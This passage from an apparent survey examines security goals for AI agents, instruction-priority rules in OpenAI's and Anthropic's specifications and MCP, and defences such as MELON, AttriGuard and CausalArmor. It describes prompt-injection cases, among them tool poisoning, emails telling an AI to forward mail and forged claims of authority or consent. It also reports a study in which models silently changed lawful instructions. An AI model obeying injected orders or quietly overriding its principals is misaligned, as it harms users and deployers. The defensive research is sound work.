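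A defender of the triad can answer that a file nobody can decrypt isn't available in any sense that matters. This argument broadens the definition of availability, just as one can broaden integrity to cover prompt injection. If the existing terms are defined broadly enough, no new term is needed.

Parker's additions help little with agents, because all six elements are properties of information. The outsider's email to the mail assistant is authentic, because it comes from the person it appears to come from. Authenticity would matter if the outsider had forged an order from the finance director.

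ISO/IEC 27000 comes closer to covering this failure. It defines information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, and notes that other properties can be involved, such as authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability, which it defines as consistent intended behaviour and results. An assistant that sends greetings to strangers on an outsider's order isn't behaving as anyone in the company intended, so it fails on reliability. The standard doesn't specify whose intention counts, though, and whether the private errand is also a failure depends on that.

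The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by the attacker's objective. Three of the objectives correspond to the triad: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Violating integrity includes making a system act against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's, so NIST uses the broad sense of integrity. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

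NIST divides indirect prompt injection into attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and doesn't use the fourth objective for it. NIST added that objective for conflicts between a system's owner and its user. Broad integrity also falls short in such conflicts in the five test cases, although the photographer in the private errand doesn't have to defeat any technical restriction.

### Longer lists

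*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust means justified confidence in what an AI system claims to know, and autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use the system. Neither goal is meant to cover a system obeying instructions it should not. Aydin treats legitimate-looking inputs that corrupt a system's reasoning as threats to "cognitive integrity", a broadened form of integrity.

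Autonomy covers a failure that integrity does not. An employee who accepts every ranking the assistant gives without thinking has lost some independent judgement, even if each ranking is right and no attacker is present. But this failure is in how the employee uses the assistant, not in whom the assistant obeys.

The experiments behind the proposal covered seven weaknesses in seven AI models, with 12,180 trials in all. Aydin compared normal operation, an attack, and an attack with a defensive prompt added. The effect of a defence is

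η = 1 − (attack success with the defence) / (attack success without it),

so that η = 1 means the defence stopped every attack, and a negative value means it made matters worse. The best result was 0.96, for a defence against emotional or eye-catching framing. The worst was −1.35, which would turn a success rate of 40 per cent into one of 94. It came from prompts that told a model to verify information when someone had planted a false statement in its context. Across the models, those prompts at best made no measurable difference.

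These are useful warnings against assuming that a defence carries over from one model to another. They don't show that trust and autonomy are separate goals, because the trials compared attacks and defences, not ways of classifying them. Aydin's risk scores for organisations also need care, because the formula rescales the seven weaknesses so that the lowest always gets zero. Attacks that gave a model a false identity or role therefore have an inherent risk of 0.00, even though their median success rate without a defence was about 22 per cent.

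Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, call the triad fundamental but drop plain integrity from the properties in their taxonomy. Four kinds take its place:

- **Goal integrity:** the agent pursues its authorised objective, and no adversary redirects it.
- **State and knowledge integrity:** nobody makes unauthorised changes to what the agent observes, remembers or retrieves.
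- **Action and authorization integrity:** the agent's actions comply with the authority it has received and with security policy.
- **Interaction and trust integrity:** the agent interprets information and instructions according to where they came from and what authority they carry.

The second is narrow integrity, and the other three divide up the broad sense. The division helps distinguish threats, since for each of the four kinds, at least two of 32 threat families affect only that kind. For instance, poisoning an agent's memory affects only state and knowledge integrity, while gaining extra privileges affects only action and authorization integrity. The private errand would probably violate action and authorization integrity if the company's restriction counts as a security policy, in which case the list covers it without a goal beyond integrity.

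The taxonomy is less settled on prompt injection, the attack that started the debate. Its main table links the attack to goal integrity and trust integrity, but in the accompanying text Baek and colleagues describe an indirect injection that leads to an authorization violation, which is not among the labels in that row. This isn't a contradiction, since they explain that the labels summarise whole families, but two people classifying the same incident could easily choose different kinds of integrity.

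They also add oversight and accountability, and physical safety for agents that control machines. Both cover failures that integrity does not. An agent can do the right thing and leave no record of who approved it, and a robot can injure someone while carrying out an authorised order using correct data.

"Agency control" does worse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines it as keeping a model within the user's intent, its tools' privileges and the organisation's policy. The survey's table maps eleven families of attack to eight objectives, and it marks four families for agency control: direct injection, indirect injection, misuse of tools and compromise of the supply chain. It also marks all four for confidentiality and integrity. The survey counts correct model behaviour as part of integrity, so the overlap is not surprising. The table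 records only the usual main effects of each family, and a particular attack might break agency control alone, but the table contains no example of this. The private errand would be an example, but it doesn't appear because it isn't an attack.

### What a separate name changes

A goal can fail the test and still be worth naming if the name makes people check something they would otherwise overlook. This effect may appear in the threat model, the list of parties that might do harm and what each can do. For example, two of the goals lead to different checks, neither of which follows from the word "integrity" alone. A company that adopted intent-to-execution integrity for its mail assistant would examine the translation tool's code, because outside tools are suspect under that goal, but would trust an authenticated employee's request. With Intent Preservation, it would check the employee's request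 against company policy but assume that the policies and the agent's configuration were sound.

A new goal is most clearly useful in test suites. Copty and colleagues chose agents for their benchmark so that one agent's ordinary duty was off limits for another. This let them test whether a defence took account of the agent's purpose or only detected suspicious wording. They also labelled out-of-scope requests separately, which showed how often a classifier without the profile missed them. Dividing requests only into attacks and harmless ones would have hidden this. But the benefit came from the label and the matching test cases, and a researcher could have used both under the heading of acceptable use.

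Audits need a definition of failure even more than tests do. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, that accountability "presupposes a definition of a breach". Without explicit limits on what an agent may do, an organisation can't measure compliance or say who was at fault. They would also count discriminatory results, unsafe recommendations and flattery of the user as breaches, which goes well beyond any of the proposals in the table.

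Some of this is possible without a new goal. US law already counts a violation of an acceptable use policy as a security incident, so a company can log the photographer's letters as one today. But the severity rating system used for EchoLeak gives a zero to any flaw that affects none of the three classic goals. An analyst who understood integrity narrowly would have to give the flaw behind the birthday greeting a zero, which would put it at the bottom of the list of repairs. Either a fourth field in the rating or a sentence in the scoring guide stating that integrity includes an agent's conduct would prevent that.

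An auditor of contextual security would also need to know the norms of the context in advance. At the workshop, some participants wanted to discard contextual integrity, the privacy theory behind the name, because agents work in settings that don't yet have well-defined norms. Others thought the theory's basic idea was sound but had to be applied in a new way. Jenkins and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement.

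Despite these benefits, having so many similar terms is confusing. In addition to intent-to-execution integrity, Santos-Grueiro uses "context-to-execution integrity" and cites earlier work on "prompt control-flow integrity" and "prompt flow integrity". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) prefers "intent alignment" and concludes that every defence it catalogued ultimately serves that goal. A term that fits every defence may describe the field's common purpose, but it can't help anyone choose between two products.

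Goals with nearly identical names can also give opposite results. Suppose a malicious add-on receives exactly the call that the agent meant to send, then steals a password. Tool-call integrity, as Forough and colleagues define it, can hold because nobody altered the call. Tool integrity, as Wenjie Qu's team defines it, fails because the add-on did something it hadn't declared. The word "intent" is also ambiguous, since intent alignment refers to what the user wants and Intent Preservation to what the deployer wants. A company buying a product that promises to protect intent would still have to ask whose intent it protects.

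## Which inputs may give orders, and which order wins

A promise to protect intent must specify whose intent counts, because several parties write text that reaches an agent. This requires deciding whether an input may direct the agent at all (admission) and which order wins when two admitted inputs conflict (precedence). The outsider's email in the first test case is a question of admission, since nobody wants the outsider to give the assistant orders. The private errand is a question of precedence, because the employee and the company are both entitled to give orders but want different things.

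The two can't be merged into a single ranking with strangers at the bottom, because a ranking only settles conflicts. In the first test case, the employee asked for a summary, and nobody told the assistant not to forward messages, so the order in the email contradicts no other instruction. An assistant that treated email as the lowest-ranking source of orders would write the summary and then forward the messages. To prevent this, the assistant must treat email as having no authority at all.

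OpenAI's rules have long covered both which inputs may give orders and which order wins. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* summarised an early edition as a ranking of platform, developer, user and tool, in that order, which covers only the second part. A separate rule required the model to treat any instruction inside a tool's output as information.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) spelled out the procedure for conflicting orders in the edition of 27 October, which has six levels:

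1. **Root:** rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override.
2. **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever built the application.
4. **User:** requests from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.
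6. **No authority:** tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message.

OpenAI reserves the term "system message" for its own instructions, so a company's system prompt is a developer message in this scheme.

The model should first collect every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction gets the level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. It should ignore instructions anywhere else, unless one of the collected instructions that still applies has delegated authority to them.

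An instruction loses to a higher-ranking one even if it conflicts only with that instruction's implied intent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news. The developer never banned sports, but the assistant should decline because the request is off topic. By the same reasoning, the company's instructions would take priority in the private errand example even if its system prompt had only described the assistant's purpose.

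Deciding which inputs may give orders is harder when a user delegates authority to a document. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered to include steps for disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. Because the user gave the page authority, the attacker's instructions have it too. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that the steps are suspicious and ask before taking them. It wants the same when a user pastes in an article that ends with an order to search the user's mail and forward the results.

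On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this edition with one organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two editions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

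Several smaller changes affect agents. The duty to limit and report side effects, such as sending email or deleting files, has moved from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this but relays Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. A new section covers how the model should use memories, earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that this includes context from tools. The model can therefore treat such material as evidence of a user's wishes without taking orders from it.

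### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) plays the same role for the Claude models but relies less on fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, so the document mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh in a "holistic" judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the two companies have moved further apart.

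Anthropic names three principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. Operators usually write the system prompt. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the three decreasing trust in roughly that order, but says this isn't a strict hierarchy. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. If an operator's limits prevent Claude from helping, Claude should still tell users that it can't help, so they can look elsewhere.

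Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider that fact when deciding how to do what its principals want. OpenAI's rule on retrieved content is nearly the same.

Neither company's general ranking specifically addresses tool descriptions. In OpenAI's scheme, a system or developer message lists the tools and their documentation. Read literally, the scheme gives a plain-text description the same authority as the message containing it, unless the developer quotes the description or marks it as untrusted. Anthropic's API places tool definitions in the system prompt, which is the operator's channel. Anthropic says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on tool integrations, so the constitution may not contain all of its guidance on them.

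### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under its 2025 specifications, an application should treat a tool's description of its behaviour as untrusted unless the description comes from a trusted server. The application should also get the user's consent before calling a tool and show the user what data the call will send. The protocol can't enforce these rules, so the protection depends on whoever builds the application.

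MCP's rule covers whether to believe a tool's description, not whether to obey it. The translation firm in the third test case may be honest that its tool needs a copy of every message. A company could trust the firm's server and believe the description, but still not want the firm to direct its mail assistant. MCP also has no rule for a conflict between a system prompt and a user.

### The academic rules compared

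The academic proposals divide the inputs differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* classifies each source as authenticated or unauthenticated at each moment, so a user who logs out loses the authority to give orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives authority only to the user, while Copty and colleagues judge the user against the organisation, the role and the developer.

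| Rule | System prompt | User's request | Tool description | Retrieved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Outranks the user | Counts within the developer's limits | Takes the level of the message it is in, unless marked as untrusted | No authority unless delegated |
| Claude's constitution | Usually outranks the user | Counts, with some protections that operators can't remove | Not singled out, and arrives with the operator's text | Information only |
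| MCP | No rule | Needed as consent to tool calls | Untrusted unless from a trusted server | Application should check it |
| Authenticated or not (*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*) | Outranks the user in words but not in the formula | Sets the objective | Not singled out | Depends on whether the source is authenticated |
| User as sole source (*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*) | No separate role | The only source of orders | Tool makers are not trusted | Only within what the user delegated |
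| Organisation over role over developer (Copty and colleagues) | Trusted, but ranks below company policy and the role | Judged against the trusted sources | Part of the developer's intent if it belongs to the configuration | Untrusted |

An authenticated source can contain an outsider's words. The first of the academic proposals counts the cooking assistant's pantry database as authenticated, and it would presumably count a company's mail server too, even though the server also delivers email from outsiders. The division works only if the system traces the text past the server to the person who wrote it. The Model Spec avoids this problem by giving no authority to anything a tool returns, whoever wrote it. As a result, a genuine order from a manager, read from the mailbox, also has no authority until the user or the developer grants it some.

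### One conflict under each rule

Suppose the company's system prompt forbids the mail assistant from forwarding mail outside the company. An employee asks it to forward a supplier's price list to a freelance designer. The translation tool's description contains an instruction to send the tool maker a copy of every message the assistant handles. The supplier's email contains a line telling any AI that reads it to send another copy to a second outside address. The account has permission to send all three messages.

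| Rule | The employee's request | The tool maker's copy | The copy that the email demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Refuse, because the developer outranks the user | Refuse, though the levels alone may not settle it | Refuse |
| Claude's constitution | Refuse, and tell the employee | Refuse, because the operator's ban covers it | Refuse |
| MCP | Ask the employee to approve the call | Don't trust the description unless the server is trusted, and ask before any call | Ask before any call |
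| Authenticated or not | The formula allows it, but the definition of direct injection forbids it | Refuse, because it doesn't serve the employee's objective | Refuse |
| User as sole source | Forward the price list | Refuse | Refuse |
| Organisation over role over developer | Refuse | Refuse if the ban is company policy, but unclear if it is only in the system prompt | Refuse |

Every rule that addresses the email rejects its demand, so researchers mostly agree about orders in retrieved content. They disagree about whether the employee's orders or the company's should win. A user-centred rule lets the employee override the company, while a deployer-centred rule lets the company override the employee. MCP leaves the decision to whoever clicks the approval button, which here is the employee the company was trying to restrict.

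Whether the deployer's or the user's orders should win depends partly on whether the losing party has an alternative. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude on the theory that those who restrict users too much will lose customers to competitors. That argument is fair for a shopping assistant, but an employee usually can't choose a different mail assistant. A better argument for putting the company's orders first at work is that the company owns the mail account and is responsible for what is sent from it. When someone installs a personal agent on their own computer, they are both the user and the deployer, so there is no conflict between the two.

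The tool maker's copy is a harder case than its column suggests. Under the Model Spec, the ban and the demand may both be developer-level instructions. A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, but this rule can't settle the conflict when both instructions are in one message. If the company connects the translation tool partway through a conversation, and the tool's description arrives in a new developer message, a literal reading of the rule favours the tool maker. The model would have to rely on the Spec's other advice to consider the scenario's overall purpose and to ask when an instruction's provenance is unclear. Copty and colleagues' ranking has the same gap, because they count the system instructions and the tools as one source, the developer's intent.

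Without the ban, every rule allows the employee's request, subject to approval under MCP. The email's demand still has no authority under the two companies' rules. But the tool maker's demand no longer conflicts with any explicit instruction. If the description has a developer's authority, someone who counts as the assistant's developer has told it to send the copy.

### Orders in a tool description

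Attackers already exploit this with a method that Kim and colleagues call tool poisoning. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* argues that agents are vulnerable to it because a model can check that a tool call has the right form, but not what the tool does.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated such an attack in April 2025. Its researchers wrote a tool that appeared to do simple arithmetic, but the tool's description told the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument, without mentioning this to the user. A widely used coding assistant followed these instructions. The user had to approve the tool call, but the approval window didn't display the full arguments. In another version, a malicious tool's description made the agent send email to the attacker's address when it used a different, trustworthy tool, even if the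 malicious tool never ran. The researchers also pointed out that a server can change a description after the user has approved it.

Tools would be hard to use if their descriptions had no authority. An agent has to be told, for example, that a calendar tool expects dates in a certain format, or that it should search for a customer's record before updating it. These are instructions, and the company that installed the tool wants the agent to follow them.

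A narrower rule would let a tool's description determine only how to call that tool. The repaired source condition for the cooking assistant already allows for this, because it depends on which details a source may decide. By installing the translation tool, the company lets the firm decide which fields hold the text and the target language, but not who receives the employee's mail or how the agent uses other tools. The company would have to put any legitimate instruction with a wider scope, such as a requirement to run an audit tool after each payment, in the system prompt under its own name.

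In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the order to fill the extra argument was formally an instruction about calling the tool. It was harmful because of where the data came from, so this rule has to be combined with limits on which data may go to which tool. Information-flow control can supply those limits, provided that its designers don't trust the tool maker by default. The Fides designers did trust the tool maker by default.

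The company could also review each description before installing the tool, and have its software reject any later change until someone has reviewed that too. The description's authority would then come from the company's approval of a particular text. A reviewer would catch the arithmetic tool easily. The translation firm states its demand openly, so a reviewer could at least refuse it. But an agent that finds new tools while working can't wait for a review, so for that agent software would have to enforce the narrow rule.

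### How well models keep to an order of priority

All of these rankings assume that a model can follow one. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to do this in their 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the system prompt above the user and the user above tool outputs. In some training examples, the lower-ranking instructions were compatible with the higher ones, and the model learned to follow both. In others they conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instructions. They reported that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63 per cent, and resistance to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, by more than 30 per cent.

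IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, in which instructions of different ranks either agree or conflict. Every model tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. Those models date from 2024, and newer training has achieved much more. In March 2026 OpenAI published IH-Challenge, a set of training problems in which software can check whether the model followed the right instruction. Training GPT-5 mini on these problems, against attacks that adapted to the model as it learned, raised its average score on 16 tests of instruction priority from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent.

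A score of 94 per cent is good for a model that settles ordinary disagreements between a developer and a user, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.9 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 46 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and an average over 16 tests isn't the success rate of any one attack.

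Broader tests measure whether models follow their makers' rules in general. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI has since built for its own Spec. Both cover much more than conflicts between instructions, including honesty and tone, so a good overall score could hide a weakness in deciding which instruction takes priority. Discussing the latest edition of the Spec, KIberblick points out that OpenAI still says its production models don't fully reflect it.

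A model can also depart from an order that nobody contradicted. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks each and counted how often they weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. One such task was to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated.

| Model | Tasks with a silent change |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
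| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in human resources, healthcare operations, financial management and legal work. In human resources, for example, the two Claude models changed 66.7 per cent of the tasks, while the other models changed 5.1 per cent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model replied in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

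Some of the changes may have been sensible, but a lawyer who wanted to soften a harsh clause would be expected to mention it. The changes matter for precedence because the model acted on a preference that no ranking contains. The Model Spec gives the model's own messages no authority, and its October 2026 edition warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Anthropic's reliance on judgment leaves more room for such decisions. This might help explain the results, but the study doesn't test that explanation, and other models with different training also made silent changes. An agent that makes such changes can resist every injected order and still be unreliable at carrying out legitimate ones.

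### Attackers who claim priority

Raghavan and Schneier dismiss rankings of instructions because "Attackers claim priority." An outsider can write in an email that the message comes from the system administrator, or from OpenAI, and overrides all earlier instructions. If the model believes the claim, the ranking puts the attacker's instructions first.

A text's rank shouldn't depend on what its writer claims. In OpenAI's format, the application assigns each message its role, and neither the model nor an outsider can change it. If someone writes in an email that it is a system message, the email is still part of a tool's output. Well-built software can also prevent the characters of a role marker in an email from becoming an actual marker. OpenAI adds that lower-ranking text must not influence how the model interprets higher-ranking rules, whether through a command, a moral appeal or a clever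 argument.

Anthropic wants Claude to judge an unverified claim of authority partly by the request attached to it. Claude should be suspicious when a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator or Anthropic and would give Claude more freedom. It can be less wary if the text would make it more careful, since it would usually accept such a request from the user anyway. This is reasonable when the risk is that Claude will do something harmful. It works less well for the mail assistant, because caution can also serve an attacker. A supplier could add a note, apparently from the company's compliance team, asking the assistant not to recommend a rival until an investigation is over. If the assistant complied, the supplier would gain as much as from the flattering offer.

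The reply answers the objection as far as labels are concerned, because software can reliably record which channel a text came through, and an attacker can't change that record by writing a sentence. But the model still has to act on the label, and training makes it do so only most of the time. Raghavan and Schneier's underlying complaint is that nothing in a language model gives one token more privileges than another, and role markers don't change that. The label is much more useful to ordinary code outside the model. Fides, for example, can refuse to send a message because of where the decision to send it came from, without relying on the model's judgment of the email.

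An attacker can also claim to have the user's permission instead of claiming a higher rank. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, a forged statement that the user had already agreed led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised replies. A model that applied the ranking perfectly would still need to know whether the user had agreed, and the safest way to check is to look only in the user's own messages.

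## Whether anyone can check that the goal was met

A checker can tell whether the user agreed to something by reading the user's own messages, but most of the proposed goals are harder to check. To tell whether the mail assistant obeyed the wrong person, the checker has to know which input caused an action, where that input came from, and whether the action serves the employee's task. In theory, the oracle functions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* supply these facts. In practice, engineers have to estimate them, and they can establish where an input came from far more reliably than the other two facts.

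### Which input caused the action

Three recent defences test why an agent acted by changing part of what the model reads and checking whether it still proposes the same action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rejects the more obvious method of asking the agent, because a hijacked model can invent a justification afterwards. Most companies can't inspect the model's internals either, because they rent their models and can see only the inputs and outputs.

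The defence in *MELON* (2025) hides the user's request:

1. The agent works on the user's task and proposes a tool call.
2. The system runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools.
3. It stores every call that the model proposes in this masked run.
4. If a call in the original run closely resembles a stored call, the system treats it as an attack.

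Suppose the employee asks for a summary and the assistant proposes to forward the finance department's messages. If it proposes the same action when nobody has asked for a summary, the instruction probably came from the mailbox.

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the retrieved text instead:

1. When the agent proposes a call, a language model rewrites the retrieved text so that it keeps the facts but sounds less like a command. For example, an instruction telling the reader to send a report turns into a remark that, according to the text, someone ought to send it.
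2. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same past actions but the rewritten text. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for innocent reasons.
3. If the agent no longer calls the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it makes an identical call, AttriGuard allows the original.
4. If it calls the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call is consistent with the user's request.

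The agent still works from the original text. When Yu He's team gave it only the rewritten text, it completed 62 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 71 per cent.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence more directly. For a proposed action *Y* and a context *C*, they calculate how much the probability of *Y* falls when they remove one part of the context, *X*:

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

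CausalArmor divides the result by the length of the call, so that long calls don't get larger scores. In the basic version, it intervenes when a piece of retrieved text has a higher score than the user's request. It then removes suspected instructions from that text, blanks out the agent's subsequent reasoning and lets the agent choose again. It runs the test only for risky actions such as sending or writing, and uses a small model for the calculation to save time.

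Minbeom Kim's team also prove a bound on the attacker's chance of success. Over *T* steps with *M* possible malicious actions, the chance is at most

*T* × *M* × e^−(β + γ),

where β measures how strongly the model prefers the user's action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours that action over a malicious one. With ten steps and five malicious actions, β + γ has to exceed about 8.5 for the bound to fall below 1 per cent. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, which is what an attacker would try to prevent, so the bound doesn't amount to an unconditional guarantee.

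Yu He's team compared several defences on AgentDojo using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Their reported results are averages over four attacks with fixed wording. One of the defences, PromptArmor, uses a language model to remove injected instructions from retrieved text.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Seconds per task, under one of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
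| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 21 |
| MELON | 54.3% | 0.3% | 17 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 32 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 165 |

Blocking calls can't by itself help an agent that nobody is attacking, so AttriGuard's nine-task lead over the undefended agent is probably due to chance or to its extra instruction to the agent about grouping calls.

The results also depend on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, MELON let through 10.5 per cent of the attacks and the undefended agent let through 15.5 per cent, while AttriGuard again stopped them all. But Yu He's team had removed 62 of the 944 attack cases because they involved only text or a user who had fully handed a decision to untrusted content. The flattering offer is of the first kind and the urgent requests are probably of the second, so AttriGuard's result doesn't cover either.

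### Influence and permission

Even a perfect measurement of influence wouldn't show whether an action was authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, so the agent has to look it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer then strongly influences the payment, but the user chose to pay Alice.

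To test how much this matters, they built 24 cases in which the user authorised the same action with the same details, and changed only whether one detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored the actions with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using two models. In all 24 cases, with both models, the action looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool.

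An unauthorised version of the action, such as a payment to Mallory, scored even worse on average, but the harmless change of source affected the score more than the switch to an unauthorised action did. When Ahad and colleagues set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms, the measure detected only 25 per cent of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5 per cent with the other.

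In a test on matched actions, AttriGuard itself blocked 47 per cent of the authorised ones and 36 per cent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The unauthorised calls were more often unchanged in the rerun, and AttriGuard allowed unchanged calls without consulting its judge.

These cases were deliberately difficult, and AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues ran complete tasks. Under conflicting instructions, the attacker's chosen outcome occurred in 24 per cent of runs without AttriGuard and 3 per cent with it. AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action 13 times, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked an authorised action nine times, and the agent did not go on to do what the user wanted in any of those cases.

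Attribution is therefore good at revealing some hijacked actions, but it can't replace a decision about what the user delegated.

### Where the input came from

Ordinary software can reliably check whether the goal was met while the information stays outside the model, because it can label each message by its source. Once a model has read several sources, those labels don't show which of them shaped its answer. CaMeL and Fides therefore carry labels through the whole computation, but agents that use them complete somewhat fewer tasks.

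Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a simpler check that looks at where an action's destination came from. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call but holds no credentials of its own. A gateway attaches them if it approves the call.
2. The gateway finds every destination in the call, such as an email address, a bank account or a web address.
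3. It approves a destination only if the user named it or if it appears in the organisation's directory, which the gateway compiled before any attack.
4. For risky actions such as deleting a file or changing a password, the user's request must also contain a suitable word, such as "delete".
5. If the call fails either rule, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

The mail assistant couldn't forward the finance messages under these rules, because the employee never mentioned the outside address. For the same reason, the rules would stop the theft in the urgent requests. They would also stop the tool maker's copy, unless the translation firm was in the directory.

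Ali and colleagues checked the rules against the tool calls that each AgentDojo attacker needs. The gateway blocked 89 per cent of the attacks that required an action with side effects (523 of 588), and it allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks. They couldn't judge another 361 attacks this way, mostly because the benchmark listed no calls for them. They replayed prepared calls without a live model, so the test shows what the gateway does when an agent obeys completely. A live agent might find another route to the attacker's goal, or fail to finish a task after a refusal.

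The gateway blocked 99 per cent of the attacks in the office and banking environments but only 66 per cent in travel. It missed attacks in which the destination was legitimate and the harm was in the text, such as a phishing link sent to a real colleague or a hotel review that the attacker wanted posted. Five of the six tasks it disrupted required the agent to invite someone whose email address was on a web page. The user had delegated the choice of address to a source the gateway treated as untrusted.

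Cryptographic signatures can establish where a request came from more reliably than a directory can, but they don't show what the request will do. In a separate simulation by Ali and colleagues, eight malicious requests had plausible roles and permissions and passed every ordinary rule. Checking signatures exposed all eight, but poisoned memories succeeded 58 per cent of the time with or without the check. The researchers generated these requests themselves, so the percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The signature check took less than a tenth of a millisecond, whereas rerunning a model takes seconds.

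### Whether the action serves the task

Judging whether an action serves a task requires understanding both, so developers usually use a second language model to do it. AgentWatcher, one of the systems that Ahad and colleagues tested, first selects the text that most influenced a proposed action. A model then applies written rules to that text to judge whether the action looks like an attack. If it does, the surrounding software cancels the action and deletes the earlier tool results before the agent continues.

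AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones when the retrieved text agreed with the user, but it flagged all 24 of each when the text conflicted with the user. In a separate test with 200 inputs, it reduced the rate of successful attacks from 16 per cent to zero, but the agent's success rate at its own tasks fell from 60 to 28 per cent.

The judge inside AttriGuard had a similar problem. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 85 per cent of the unauthorised calls that reached it, but also 66 per cent of the authorised ones. A judge can still be better than a rigid rule. When Yu He's team replaced the judge with a requirement that the two calls match exactly, AttriGuard still stopped every attack, but the agent completed 65 per cent of its ordinary tasks instead of 71 per cent.

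*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* cites older AgentDojo results as evidence that checking whether an agent's actions align with its task works better than marking where text came from. A filter that removes unneeded tools reduced successful attacks by 88 per cent, and a detector of injected text reduced them by 86 per cent. Marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request reduced them by at most 28 per cent. But the detector is a doubtful example of an alignment check, because it looks for suspicious text and doesn't compare actions with the task. When there was no attack, it also lowered the agent's task completion rate from 69 to 41.5 per cent.

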